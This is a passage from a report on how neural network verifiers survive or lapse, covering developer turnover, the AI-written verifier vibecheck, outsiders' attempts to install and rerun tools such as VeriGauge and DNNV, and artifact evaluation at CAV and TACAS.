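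Automatic tests are better evidence that a verifier still works than any date. Vehicle's developers noted that NNV had none running on its repository. The NNV team has since added them, according to *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026). A server now builds the code and runs tests, including regression tests on established benchmarks, for each commit and proposed change. Because a change to the code starts the tests, they could miss a failure that a new driver or MATLAB release causes while nobody is committing code.

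Even a well-maintained tool can be awkward to depend on. In April 2023, Vehicle's developers rejected α,β-CROWN, which had by then won two competitions in a row, because it had limited compatibility and no numbered versions or packaged distribution. A project that builds on a verifier needs to be able to specify a version and get the same one a year later.

### Who stays and who goes

Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues give the members of each competition team, so it is possible to count who came back.

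| Tool | Team in 2025 | Of these, also in 2026 | New in 2026 | Team in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| NNV | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| nnenum | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| CORA | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Eight of the fourteen people on the α,β-CROWN, NNV and nnenum teams in 2025 were no longer on them a year later. The three professors, Huan Zhang (α,β-CROWN), Taylor Johnson (NNV) and Stanley Bak (nnenum), all stayed. Nobody left the other three teams.

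These figures overstate how many people stopped working on the tools. The α,β-CROWN team thanks four of its five missing members for helping to develop the verifier in 2026, explaining that they didn't work directly on the competition's benchmarks. The two people missing from NNV's team, Diego Manzanas Lopez and Navid Hashemi, co-authored the paper by Tumlin and colleagues, although their authorship may partly reflect earlier work. Only two of the eight have no such connection to their tool in 2026.

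The three teams handed over their work differently. At Illinois, six newcomers joined while Xiangru Zhong, the student lead, was still there and most of the previous year's members were still contributing, which are close to ideal conditions for a handover. At Stony Brook, Bak was the only person on both nnenum teams, so the new members had to learn the code from him or by reading it. He could help them because he wrote it, and he is the sole author of the 2021 paper that introduced it. A supervisor who had only advised on a student's program would probably find this harder.

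Julien Lehmann stayed on PyRAT's team after moving from CEA-List, where he was in 2025, to OCamlPro, a French software company, where he was in 2026. Serge Durand joined the team list in 2026, but he was first author of a 2022 paper on ReCIPH, a rule PyRAT uses to choose where to split the input region.

NeuralSAT has not yet had a handover. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen were the whole team in both years, and Duong is first author of all eleven papers the team cites for the tool. If Duong left, Nguyen would have to find someone else who could work on a program that combines a logic solver with GPU-based bounding. Of the six maintained tools, NeuralSAT looks the most vulnerable to a single departure.

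### The groups that stopped

ERAN had more developers than most verifiers. In April 2024 its README listed nine contacts, and most of those whose roles it described looked after one component each. One person was the contact for ELINA, the underlying numerical library, another for the GPU code, and another for geometric transformations such as rotation. The ELINA contact already had addresses at the University of Illinois and the company VMware, and two others had student addresses at ETH. This arrangement works well while everyone is in the same building, but once people leave, a user whose installation fails may have to work out which component is at fault and then write to someone who has a different job.

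Installing ERAN can fail at many points. Users following the SRI Lab's instructions must compile two arithmetic libraries, a geometry library and part of Gurobi 9.1.2 before building ELINA and ERAN's other components. One of the arithmetic libraries is downloaded from the lab's server, so the instructions work as written only while the lab keeps that server running.

Oxford's OVAL research group, which developed *oval bab*, also still described its code as state-of-the-art in November 2024, more than three years after the tool's only ranked competition. Neither group was necessarily trying to mislead anyone, since a README is usually accurate when written and its authors have little reason to tone it down later.

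VeriNet is the verifier whose development most likely moved into a company. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial College London developed it, and Lomuscio later founded SafeIntelligence, a sponsor of the 2026 competition. VeriNet's 2022 competition version was already private. SafeIntelligence may have taken over the code, which would explain why a successful tool disappeared from public competition, but this evidence doesn't establish that it did.

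No comparable explanation is available for Planet, Neurify or MIPVerify. Planet and Neurify never entered VNN-COMP, and MIPVerify entered only in 2020. All three were early verifiers, and their developers may have considered the work done once faster methods existed.

### Does a permanent employee keep a tool alive?

Verifiers may survive because someone with a permanent job is responsible for them. Doctoral students leave after a few years, whereas a professor or institute researcher can recruit the next developer. All six maintained tools fit this explanation, since each had a professor or institute staff on its team in both 2025 and 2026.

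A permanent employee may be necessary to keep a verifier maintained, but is clearly not enough. Nearly every academic verifier has a professor involved, including those whose development stopped. Martin Vechev, who heads the SRI Lab, is the last author of all eight papers in ERAN's README. OVAL belonged to an established research group. Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, both senior authors on Reluplex, were still working together on Marabou seven years later.

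Sarthak Das of IIT Gandhinagar has entered SobolBox in the competition two years in a row as its only listed developer. He describes it as a spiritual successor to INNVerS, which two other developers prepared for the 2021 competition but never submitted. David Shriver entered Agate without any affiliation. Both tools are too new to show whether one person can maintain a verifier for long without an institution.

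A better predictor may be whether the group keeps publishing research that uses the same program, because each new paper gives students a reason to keep the old code working. The α,β-CROWN verifier combines work from seven methods papers and libraries that its team cites, from the original CROWN to a recent cutting-plane technique. In 2025 the team added a framework called Clip-and-Verify, which it says more than halved the size and running time of some control problems.

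Tumlin and colleagues explain that the Vanderbilt group's newer methods, such as those for video classifiers and for errors in a network's weights, had been independent prototypes with separate interfaces. For version 3 of NNV, the group merged them into the tool and wrote a common set of instructions for developers. Universities seldom reward this kind of maintenance, but the group was able to publish it as a tool paper. The group also prepares NNV releases for particular conferences and competitions and names them accordingly on the verivital release page, for example "cav2023" and "vnncomp2024".

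For several years, the lab also added the methods from each new paper to ERAN. It then wrote MN-BaB, a new program for branch and bound on GPUs, and its later adaptation of MN-BaB for SABR suggests that its interest had shifted towards training. The lab still had its professor and funding, but it no longer needed ERAN for its research.

Other explanations fit the survivors about as well. CORA and NNV also analyse control systems, so they have users who may not care about VNN-COMP. Althoff introduced CORA in 2015, before most neural network verifiers existed. Johnson and Bak also run the competition as its general chairs. Fifteen tools are too few to tell these explanations apart, and most survivors have several advantages at once.

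### From Reluplex to Marabou

Marabou replaced Reluplex with a new program, but all five Reluplex authors worked on it. *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Huang and colleagues, 2019) lists them among its thirteen authors. Within five years, most of the developers had changed and the project had spread to more places. Version 2.0 (Wu and colleagues) had seventeen authors, of whom only five had been on the 2019 paper and three on Reluplex. Their institutions included Stanford, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Heriot-Watt, Strathclyde and the Japanese security company NRI Secure.

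Some of the newer authors came to Marabou as users. Matthew Daggitt and Wen Kokke develop Vehicle, and Marabou is the only verifier that Vehicle officially supports. Vehicle's developers have a reason to help maintain Marabou because their project depends on it, and this may be one of Marabou's best protections against abandonment.

Marabou's situation after July 2024 is harder to judge. Haoze Wu, the version 2.0 paper's corresponding author, was at Amherst College and VMware Research by 2026, but it is unclear whether this explains the tool's absence from recent competitions. Even if Wu no longer works on Marabou day to day, it still has senior authors at two universities who could take responsibility for it.

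Reluplex survives mainly through its benchmark, the paper's ten ACAS Xu properties, which Ladner and colleagues still use. In the original experiments, solving one could take from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Verifiers in 2026 had a limit of 116 seconds for each. Reluplex is also one of nine verifiers that the DNNV (Deep Neural Network Verification) framework offers to install, but DNNV needs a version of Python older than 3.10.

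### From NNV to n2v

Vanderbilt is still replacing NNV with n2v, and the same four people entered both tools in 2026. They chose Python for n2v to make adoption easier. Python also gives n2v direct access to PyTorch, where most researchers already build their networks.

The rewrite keeps the central idea, a way of describing regions called a star set. A star set consists of a centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ, and limits on how far one may move along them:

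all points c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ for which Pα ≤ q.

Here P and q encode the limits as linear inequalities on the weights α. For a linear layer, the verifier transforms only the centre and the directions, and the inequalities stay the same. A ReLU that could be either on or off splits the star into two, each with one more inequality.

The small network from earlier, which computes h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and y = h1 + h2, needs only one such split. For x between 0 and 1, the pair (h1, h2) lies in the star α(1, 0) with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1. For x between −1 and 0, it lies in α(0, −1) with −1 ≤ α ≤ 0. Adding the two coordinates gives y = α in the first star and y = −α in the second, so y is at most 1 in both. This method is exact, but the number of stars can double at every undecided ReLU, so NNV runs coarser approximations first.

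Vanderbilt and Stony Brook each entered an old tool and a new one in the same year, so each pair can be compared. These are Ladner and colleagues' figures for the regular track, with the winner's included for reference.

| | NNV | n2v | nnenum | vibecheck | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1,149.5 | 984.5 | 489.3 | 2,278.6 | 2,344.0 |
| Properties reported as proved | 1,028 | 632 | 683 | 1,947 | 1,982 |
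| Counterexamples | 963 | 1,045 | 695 | 1,161 | 1,182 |
| Wrong answers or missing counterexamples | 0 | 0 | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| Start-up time (seconds) | 8.2 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

n2v found more counterexamples than NNV and started in half the time, but reported only 61 per cent as many proofs. Both tools can also use a statistical method, conformal inference, which gives a probabilistic guarantee from samples. The figures don't separate such results from proper proofs, so some caution is necessary when comparing either tool with the others.

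NNV also has many features that n2v's developers don't mention in their description of the new tool, such as verification of graph networks, video classifiers and fairness properties. Tumlin and colleagues added these to the MATLAB version in the same year that n2v first competed. For now, the same core team maintains both verifiers. Unlike NNV's repository, which belongs to the group's account, n2v's belongs to the personal account of Samuel Sasaki, one of its developers. He could easily transfer it to the group, but would need to do so before leaving.

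### vibecheck

Stony Brook's new verifier, vibecheck, went much further beyond its predecessor. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who were also on the 2026 nnenum team, built it with Claude Code over two months, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what you want and letting it write the code. Bak described the work in *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding*, published in July 2026.

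vibecheck combines most of the techniques in the field. It has bound propagation, star sets and the simpler regions called zonotopes, in which each weight α just lies between −1 and 1. It also has MILP solving and the kind of slope tuning that α,β-CROWN introduced. For splitting, it has a branch-and-bound solver that runs on the GPU, which the developers describe as "maybe new". That could be ordinary caution about claiming a discovery, or it could mean that they aren't sure where the agent's design came from. Ladner and colleagues are inconsistent about one practical matter: their summary of the tools shows no external licence for vibecheck, while the team's own description includes Gurobi.

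It entered every benchmark and came second, 2.8 per cent behind α,β-CROWN, scoring more than four and a half times as many points as nnenum. It solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and also came second in the extended track.

The comparison with nnenum exaggerates the coding agent's contribution, because vibecheck ran on a machine with a GPU and nnenum ran on one without. nnenum's total score is also limited because it was designed mainly for ReLU networks and its developers list only twelve benchmarks for it. Programmers rewriting nnenum for GPUs by hand would surely have improved its score too, but they would probably have needed much longer than two months.

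The comparison with α,β-CROWN is more impressive, because vibecheck almost matched a tool that developers at several universities had built over years. But Wehbe and Bak could use the α,β-CROWN team's published methods and test on thousands of public benchmark problems from earlier years. Bak had also worked on verifiers for years and could presumably recognise a bad design or an implausible result. The case is strong evidence that experts can now reimplement known verification methods cheaply, but much weaker evidence about inventing new methods or about what someone without Bak's experience could do.

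The developers did not report what the AI model cost in their competition description, but a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, gives a rough idea of scale. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reports that rewriting Bun in the language Rust used about $165,000 worth of tokens at list prices. The agents produced 690 million tokens of output and repeatedly reread stored text. Claude Code then switched to the new version, and few users noticed. Bun is far bigger than a typical verifier, so vibecheck presumably cost much less. Even a substantial fraction of $165,000 would be comparable to the cost of employing a doctoral student for a year or two, and the student would need longer.

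When a student leaves, a research group usually either finds a successor who can learn the code or lets the tool lapse. Now that rewriting takes little work, a professor can also consider starting again with current libraries and the newest file formats, and without the old tool's workarounds. Vanderbilt and Stony Brook both wrote new verifiers while they were still maintaining old ones, which suggests that neither group saw its existing code as the best base for future work.

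It is unclear whether anybody understands the new code well enough to trust and repair it. The competition results are somewhat reassuring, since no other tool refuted any of vibecheck's 1,947 claimed proofs, whereas nnenum had 58 wrong or unsupported answers. But an error in a rarely used part of vibecheck could go unnoticed. α,β-CROWN's agreement with vibecheck is also less independent than it looks, because vibecheck imitates some of the same methods and the model that wrote it may have learned from α,β-CROWN's public code. Both programs could therefore contain the same mistake.

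The next student might have more to work out when repairing vibecheck than when repairing a conventional verifier. At least one person once knew why each part of a conventional verifier was there, but possibly nobody ever knew this about vibecheck beyond the level of detail at which Wehbe and Bak gave instructions and read the results. But Wehbe also worked on nnenum without having written it, and inheriting unfamiliar code is normal in this field. A coding agent could help the next student by explaining or fixing either program.

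An agent's repair carries a danger specific to verifiers. If a change makes a bound slightly too tight, the program will prove more properties and run faster, so a developer who looks only at benchmark results may accept it. Someone has to check the mathematics or use test problems with known answers to notice the error, so testing may take up the time that a group saves on programming.

vibecheck is at least in safe hands for the moment, since its repository belongs to Bak's own account and he has a permanent interest in it. nnenum's future is less certain. The group improved it in 2026 and has not announced its retirement, but it now has a stronger tool with the same owner. If nnenum does lapse, vibecheck can take over its practical uses. It cannot stand in for nnenum in published comparisons, because a researcher who wants to check an old result against nnenum needs the original program,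 and needs it to run.

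## Outsiders' attempts to install and rerun verifiers

Few people have published an account of installing a verifier that somebody else wrote. The most detailed is *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis* by Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024) of Dakota State University, who tried to rerun the VeriGauge toolkit and got only part of it to work. A group at Leiden University had more success with eight verifiers on 79 networks, and one of its students later built an installer for four tools. Most of this work predates 2025, so it describes libraries and versions that many current verifiers no longer use.

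### Rerunning VeriGauge

Secure Learning Lab's *VeriGauge* toolkit provides one interface for running about twenty methods of proving that small changes to an image cannot change a network's answer. It accompanies *SoK* (2020), a survey of such methods by Linyi Li and colleagues. According to the toolkit's README, much of the code comes from five earlier research projects, including ERAN and CROWN-IBP, each copied into its own folder.

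Moulton and colleagues began with a Windows 11 computer with a recent Nvidia card, the RTX 4090. They ran Ubuntu 22.04 through WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows. The first failures came from non-Python packages. ERAN's installation script specified exact versions of several, including Gurobi 9.1.0 and the arithmetic libraries GMP and MPFR. These versions were no longer easy to obtain, but the team eventually found copies.

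The team next tried to install the Python packages in VeriGauge's requirements file. Some of the listed versions were no longer available, and one package, cdd, would not install because its set-up script contained a Python 2-style print statement. The team downloaded cdd and edited the script by hand, which was probably unnecessary. The reference they give for cdd leads to a command-line utility for moving between folders, whereas ERAN needs a geometry library whose Python package is called pycddlib. Programs import pycddlib under the name "cdd", so whoever wrote the requirements file may have listed the import name by mistake. The team's final list of 23 working packages includes pycddlib but not cdd.

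TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, caused more trouble. VeriGauge's interface uses PyTorch, but other parts of its code call a TensorFlow module named "contrib", which Google removed in version 2.0. Converting the code to the new version would have taken a lot of manual work, so the team kept TensorFlow 1.15.4, which doesn't install on Python 3.8 or later. Ubuntu 22.04 no longer offered Python 3.7, so they had to install it separately, taking care not to replace the Python version that the operating system relied on.

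VeriGauge then failed to find the GPU, because the new driver and CUDA toolkit didn't work with its old libraries. The team installed an older toolkit but kept the driver, which Windows also needed. They had learned that the original MNIST tests (on images of handwritten digits) ran on a GTX 1080, so they found an older computer with that card and started again with Ubuntu 20.04. *SoK* names a different card, a Tesla T4.

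On the older computer the program started, but it ran out of memory. Linux had only 8 of the machine's 16 GB, so the team gave it all 16, and when that failed they added 64 GB of swap space on disk. The program got further, then tried to allocate 18.5 GB of GPU memory on a card with 8 GB. The newer computer's RTX 4090 had 24 GB, which would have been enough, but the software couldn't run on that computer.

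The team then worked out from the documentation what their command meant and cut it down to one method, k-ReLU, which bounds several ReLUs together, on one network with seven layers of 1,024 units. The simplified command ran. They list sixteen tests that eventually finished, but many others stopped with errors.

### How a dependency chain breaks

VeriGauge could become hard to install without anyone changing it. Each program in an installation works only with certain versions of the programs it depends on, so the installation succeeds only if some combination of versions meets every program's requirements. When VeriGauge's developers wrote it, the current versions all worked together. By 2024, its requirements led to software that nobody distributed by default. The "contrib" module needed TensorFlow 1.x, which needed Python 3.7 or older, which Ubuntu had dropped.

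Newer hardware can also make an old verifier harder to run. A GPU library contains code compiled for the cards available at the time. PyTorch 1.4, which the team had to use, came out in January 2020, so its developers could not have tested it on the RTX 4090, which Nvidia launched in October 2022. A new card also needs a new driver.

Bundling made this worse because all five research projects inside VeriGauge share one Python environment, so the one with the oldest requirements restricts the rest. A researcher who wanted only one of the newer methods might have had less trouble installing it from its own repository. VeriGauge also depends on trained networks that users download from a Google Drive folder, which will work only as long as its owner keeps it.

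Some of the difficulties came from the team's own set-up. According to its README, VeriGauge was tested on Linux and macOS, and the developers could not guarantee that it would run on Windows. On a computer with only Linux installed, the team could have replaced the driver, and Linux would have had all the memory from the start. They would still have had to deal with TensorFlow and Python 3.7.

### What the rerun measured

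Moulton and colleagues compared their k-ReLU run with figures on the survey's website. The added last column gives the standard error, which is roughly how much a rate measured on only 100 images would typically differ from the published rate by chance alone.

| Network | Published | Rerun | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.05% | 95.00% | 0.05 | 2.2 |
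| Adv1 | 98.00% | 98.00% | 0.00 | 1.4 |
| Cadv1 | 96.89% | 96.00% | 0.89 | 1.7 |
| Adv3 | 83.27% | 78.00% | 5.27 | 3.7 |
| Cadv3 | 35.87% | 28.00% | 7.87 | 4.8 |

The team calls the largest differences profound and cites them as evidence that the original study is hard to reproduce. But according to *SoK*, VeriGauge evaluates each method on a fixed set of 100 test images, which is why every figure in the rerun column is a whole percentage. Published figures such as 35.87 per cent can't come from 100 images. They would fit MNIST's full test set of 10,000.

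For the last row, the standard error is

√(0.3587 × 0.6413 / 100) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points,

so the difference of 7.87 points is about 1.6 standard errors. A random sample of 100 images would miss the true rate by at least that much about 12 per cent of the time. The five rows also share the same images, so a slightly difficult set would lower several of them together. Chance is therefore a sufficient explanation for the whole table.

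The team reports that each log file had 200 lines. If each line stood for a different image, the standard error would fall to 3.4 points and a difference this large would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. However, percentages of 200 images can end in .5, and none of the five figures does, so it is more likely that each image appears twice.

A bigger problem is that the table probably doesn't compare verifier results at all. The published column comes from a part of the website headed "Clean Accuracy", which is the share of unaltered images that a network classifies correctly, measured without a verifier. The rerun column matches it so closely that it is probably clean accuracy too. Moulton and colleagues took "Adv" and "Cadv" to mean increasingly severe tests, but in *SoK* the labels refer to training methods. "Adv" networks are trained with adversarial examples, and "cadv"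 networks with a method that makes robustness easier to prove.

The only log line that the team prints supports this reading. It contains the entries "True", 0 and 60.05, which they interpret as an image verified to be robust, with 60.05 as an upper bound on the network's output. But *SoK* gives each method 60 seconds per image, so the line more plausibly means that the network classified the image correctly and k-ReLU then ran out of time without proving anything. In the survey's results for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, k-ReLU proved robustness for none of the images on networks of this design.

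The team also could not find a way to reproduce the survey's "Empirical Robust Accuracy". This is probably the accuracy under a standard attack called PGD, which is among the sixteen tests they list as finished. They may have had the result already without recognising it, since the names in the survey differ from those in the code. The README refers users to a dictionary in a Python file that translates between them. The paper is therefore good evidence that VeriGauge was hard to install and its output hard to interpret, but gives no reason to think the survey's verification results were wrong.

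Moulton and colleagues also confuse incomplete verifiers with unsound ones. They exclude incomplete verifiers from further discussion, writing that these cannot guarantee robustness even when they report it. Interval propagation is incomplete, but its upper bound of 2 on the small network's output still proves that the output stays below 2.5. The k-ReLU method that the team later ran is also incomplete.

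### DNNV and its author's return

*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presented a common front end for thirteen verifiers to make them easier to use. At the time, almost every tool had its own input format. Reluplex and Neurify hard-coded the properties they checked, so checking a new one could mean editing the source code and recompiling. Neurify's developers had published a benchmark based on a self-driving car network, but nobody else had used it because no other tool could read it.

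A DNNV user supplies a network in ONNX, a property in a small language based on Python, and the name of a verifier. DNNV then rewrites the problem into something that the verifier accepts. One rewrite removes batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values and that several verifiers could not read. If the layer before it computes Wx + b, and the normalisation turns each result z into γ(z − μ)/s + β, with γ, μ, s and β fixed after training, then the two together compute

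(γ/s)Wx + γ(b − μ)/s + β.

This has the same form as the first layer but with different numbers, so DNNV can replace both layers with one without changing the network's behaviour.

DNNV can also rewrite the property. Some verifiers could check only robustness, meaning that the network's predicted class stays the same throughout a region. To check with such a verifier whether the small network's output y stays below 1.5, DNNV can add a final layer that turns the network into a classifier with the classes "fine" and "violation". The original property holds exactly when the classifier outputs "fine" for every allowed input. If the verifier reports a counterexample, DNNV runs the network on it to confirm that it violates the property.

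Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks from papers about the thirteen verifiers and checked which benchmarks each tool could run on. They left out 24 combinations in which the benchmark's networks contained functions that the tool could never handle. Of the remaining 223, the tools supported 68 (30 per cent) on their own and 166 (74 per cent) through DNNV. DNNV raised the number of supported benchmarks from one to thirteen for nnenum and from five to sixteen for Planet. "Support" here means only that the tool could be run on the benchmark, and it might still time out on every problem. Even so, the result shows that much of the apparent incompatibility between verifiers came from file formats and could be fixed with a few thousand lines of Python.

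DNNV then began to go out of date, like the tools it was meant to support. Its last listed release, version 0.6.0, dates from August 2022. The newest Python version it accepts, 3.9, stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025. The package page offers a prebuilt Docker image, but the image leaves out the verifiers that need Gurobi. A front end stays useful only while someone keeps it compatible with both the verifiers and Python, and for DNNV that work seems to have depended largely on one person.

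David Shriver returned to the field in 2026, unaffiliated, with Agate, which carries on one of DNNV's ideas by merging the network and the property into a single network whose output shows whether a counterexample exists. DNNF, the tool Shriver's team entered in 2021, did much the same in several pieces. Agate reads VNN-LIB instead of DNNV's own property language and uses JAX, Google's numerical library. Shriver calls it an early implementation, and Ladner and colleagues note that the full source is available on request, so outsiders can't yet just download and build it.

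Translators have also become less necessary since VNN-COMP settled on common formats. A user who wants to compare current tools can give them the same two files, and needs a translator such as DNNV mainly for older tools.

### Eight verifiers on 79 networks

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of verifiers by people who hadn't written them, reported in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*. They wanted to know how the tools perform for practitioners using default settings, whereas competition teams adjust their tools to each benchmark. They gathered 41 networks trained on MNIST and 38 trained on CIFAR-10 from public repositories, and checked each network's robustness to small changes in each of 100 images. The experiments took about sixteen years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

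König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, explains how the group chose the tools. It considered complete verifiers that had finished in the top five of VNN-COMP in 2021 or 2022, or that DNNV supported. Twelve met these conditions, and the group left out four:

| Tool left out | Reason |
|---|---|
| ERAN | MN-BaB had replaced it |
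| Planet | BaB, an early version of Oxford's verifier, had replaced it |
| Reluplex | Marabou had replaced it |
| MIPVerify | DNNV didn't support it for local robustness |

The reason for omitting MIPVerify is puzzling, because Shriver and colleagues had described local robustness as the only property type that MIPVerify accepts. Perhaps the support broke in a later version of DNNV. Failed installation was not the group's reason for excluding any of the four. The conditions had already excluded most tools that would have been hard to run, since a high competition ranking or a DNNV wrapper meant that someone had recently got the tool working.

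The group ran five verifiers through DNNV on CPUs and three others directly on GPUs. Problems continued even after the programs started. The next table shows the results for the five DNNV verifiers on the 2,500 CIFAR-10 problems whose networks used only ReLUs, which all five accept in principle. Each verifier had an hour and 3 GB of memory per problem.

| Tool | Solved | Other errors | Out of time | Out of memory |
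|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurify | 915 | 1,400 | 70 | 115 |
| VeriNet | 841 | 1,400 | 59 | 200 |
| Marabou | 400 | 1,400 | 300 | 400 |
| BaBSB | 307 | 1,472 | 521 | 200 |
| nnenum | 76 | 1,400 | 0 | 1,024 |

More than half of all attempts ended in an error unrelated to time or memory. König attributes these errors to the structure of the networks or to undefined causes, and adds that most would be difficult to resolve without detailed knowledge of the verifier. Four verifiers each failed exactly 1,400 times, which equals 14 whole networks at 100 problems per network. Verifiers with separate code are unlikely to reject the same number of networks by coincidence. The more likely cause is DNNV, the program they all ran through, whose version 0.4.8 may have been unable to translate those 14 networks. König acknowledges that using the tools' own interfaces might have avoided some of the errors.

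On MNIST, three of the five had no such errors, but Neurify had 1,000. Most of its unsolved problems involved networks that expected images with three dimensions, and Neurify accepts only two or four. A single image with one colour channel can be stored with two, three or four dimensions without changing its pixel values, so someone who knew the program could probably have fixed this quickly. A practitioner who saw only the error message might have concluded that Neurify couldn't verify the network.

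Old tools still did well where they ran. Neurify, from 2018, solved the most CIFAR-10 problems of the five despite its 1,400 errors. Among the GPU tools, Oxford's BaDNB, part of the OVAL verifier, solved 2,332 of the same 2,500 problems, compared with 1,828 for α,β-CROWN and 1,639 for MN-BaB. OVAL was no longer entered in the competition by then. On the MNIST problems, α,β-CROWN solved 2,247 and BaDNB only 1,188, mostly because BaDNB didn't support some of the networks and hit unexplained technical errors. König and colleagues conclude that no single verifier is best on every problem, so losing an old tool can remove the only practical way to solve some problems.

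These results describe versions from several years ago. α,β-CROWN in particular has changed a great deal since then, so this ranking is a poor basis for choosing a tool in 2026. The kinds of failure are more likely to have persisted, because the ONNX standard still allows far more than any verifier can read.

### An installer for four tools

Corné Spek, a master's student at Leiden whose supervisors included König, dealt with installation more directly. *Auto-Verify* (Spek, 2023) describes a Python package that installs α,β-CROWN, nnenum, VeriNet and OVAL-BaB with a single command each and runs them all through the same interface. Spek considered DNNV but noted that it lacked recent GPU tools and was seldom updated.

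Auto-Verify gives each verifier its own environment, so two tools can require incompatible versions of PyTorch, which VeriGauge's shared environment didn't allow. Whenever someone changes an important part of Auto-Verify's code, automatic tests install every supported tool in an empty Docker container. If an outside package disappears, the next test should fail and alert the developers, but this depends on someone still changing the code.

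Spek's experiments show that a clean installation doesn't ensure that a tool will handle a user's networks. All four tools installed, and Spek ran them with default settings and a limit of five minutes per problem:

| Tool | MNIST: errors | MNIST: unsolved | CIFAR-10: errors | CIFAR-10: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0% | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| nnenum | 0% | 6% | 82% | 82% |
| VeriNet | 8% | 15% | 22% | 37% |
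| OVAL-BaB | 0% | 48% | 0% | 63% |

The "unsolved" columns include both errors and timeouts. There were 2,500 MNIST problems and 3,300 CIFAR-10 problems. nnenum's error rate on CIFAR-10 is what one would expect if it failed on every problem for 27 of the 33 networks and ran normally on the other six. In that case, someone using one of those six networks would have found it fast and reliable.

OVAL-BaB's results are hard to reconcile with König's. In one study the tool solved 93 per cent of the CIFAR-10 problems and beat α,β-CROWN, but in the other it solved 37 per cent and came far behind. Both studies used default settings, the same perturbation size and the same GPU model, the GTX 1080 Ti. König's one-hour limit doesn't seem to explain the difference, since BaDNB took less than two minutes on average. The sets of networks differed, and the studies may have used different versions or default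 methods within the OVAL framework. Two researchers from the same group still ranked the same two tools in opposite order. To be repeatable, a published comparison of verifiers "with default settings" needs to include the exact version and configuration file.

Outsiders are also largely confined to the default settings. Spek set out to tune the settings automatically, but the developers had not documented which combinations were valid. When Spek tried random settings for α,β-CROWN on random MNIST problems, 30 per cent of the runs ended in an undefined error. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the automatically tuned combinations of tools did worse than the untuned ones.

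In June 2026, after the thesis was finished, the package page of ada-verona's *Neural Network Robustness Analysis Framework*, a tool for measuring robustness, still gave instructions for adding verifiers through Auto-Verify. The page warned that users on macOS, and sometimes on Linux, may first have to install another program, SWIG, so the installer itself depends on software that could become unavailable.

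### Which attempts get published

A failure rate can't be calculated from these cases. The two Leiden studies share supervisors and hardware, so the cases come from only two independent groups of outsiders, one of which tried a single toolkit. People are also more likely to write about an installation that failed. Moulton and colleagues prepared their paper for a security conference that had asked for reproduction studies, and a report that VeriGauge installed easily would probably not have been enough for a paper. Many researchers must have installed a verifier without trouble, used it as a baseline and reported only its results.

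An author who can't get a competing tool to run often compares against a different one without telling readers why the first is missing. König is unusual in listing every tool considered and explaining each omission. If more authors did this, their papers would gradually form a record of which verifiers outsiders can still run.

In these cases, outsiders could usually get old software to start if they were willing to search for packages and, in one case, an old computer. The problems came afterwards, when they ran into unreadable networks, unexplained errors and output that they could misinterpret, and had no developer to ask. Newer libraries don't remove these problems, which also affected α,β-CROWN in 2023, when its developers were actively maintaining it.

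Coding agents should make it much easier to find a compatible set of software versions, since this mostly means reading error messages and trying again. Claude Code, which wrote vibecheck, is capable of this. An agent could also translate VeriGauge's TensorFlow code into current PyTorch, a job that Moulton and colleagues rejected as too much manual work. The translation would be a new program, so someone would have to show that it gives the same answers as the original before using it to check the survey's figures. That might still require finding a GTX 1080 to run the original.

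## Artifact evaluation at verification conferences

Some conferences hold an artifact evaluation around the time they publish a paper. A committee of outside volunteers downloads the paper's software (the artifact), tries to run it and awards badges that authors display on the paper's first page. Beyer and Winter (2025), in *Artifact Evaluations for Stronger Research Results*, trace the practice to a software engineering conference in 2011. Three conferences matter most for neural network verifiers. CAV (Computer Aided Verification) published Reluplex, Marabou and DNNV. TACAS (Tools and Algorithms for the Construction and Analysis of Systems) is one of the ETAPS conferences, and SAIV is a smaller symposium on AI verification that hosts VNN-COMP.

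### From submission to badge

CAV's *Artifact Evaluation* rules for 2026 gave authors ten days after acceptance to submit an artifact. They uploaded a Docker image, a virtual machine image or a package that installs on a standard virtual machine, with instructions and a licence. At least two committee members then had six days for a "smoke test", in which they set up the artifact and ran a short trial without checking the paper's claims. Authors had five days to fix technical faults. In the 16-day full review, the reviewers compared the artifact's output with the paper.

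ETAPS's *TACAS 2026* gives a different timetable for tool papers, whose authors submitted the artifact two weeks after the paper. The programme committee could therefore consider the artifact's results before accepting or rejecting the paper. If the smoke test failed, reviewers could send one set of questions and authors could reply once, but authors couldn't change their files.

| | CAV 2025 | CAV 2026 | TACAS 2026 |
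|---|---|---|---|
| Tool papers | Compulsory | Optional | Compulsory |
| Other papers | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| Badges expected of tool papers | At least Functional | None | Functional and Available |
| Artifact deadline to result | 35 days | 32 days | 53 days for tool papers, 35 for others |
| Repairs after the smoke test | Allowed | Allowed | Answers only |

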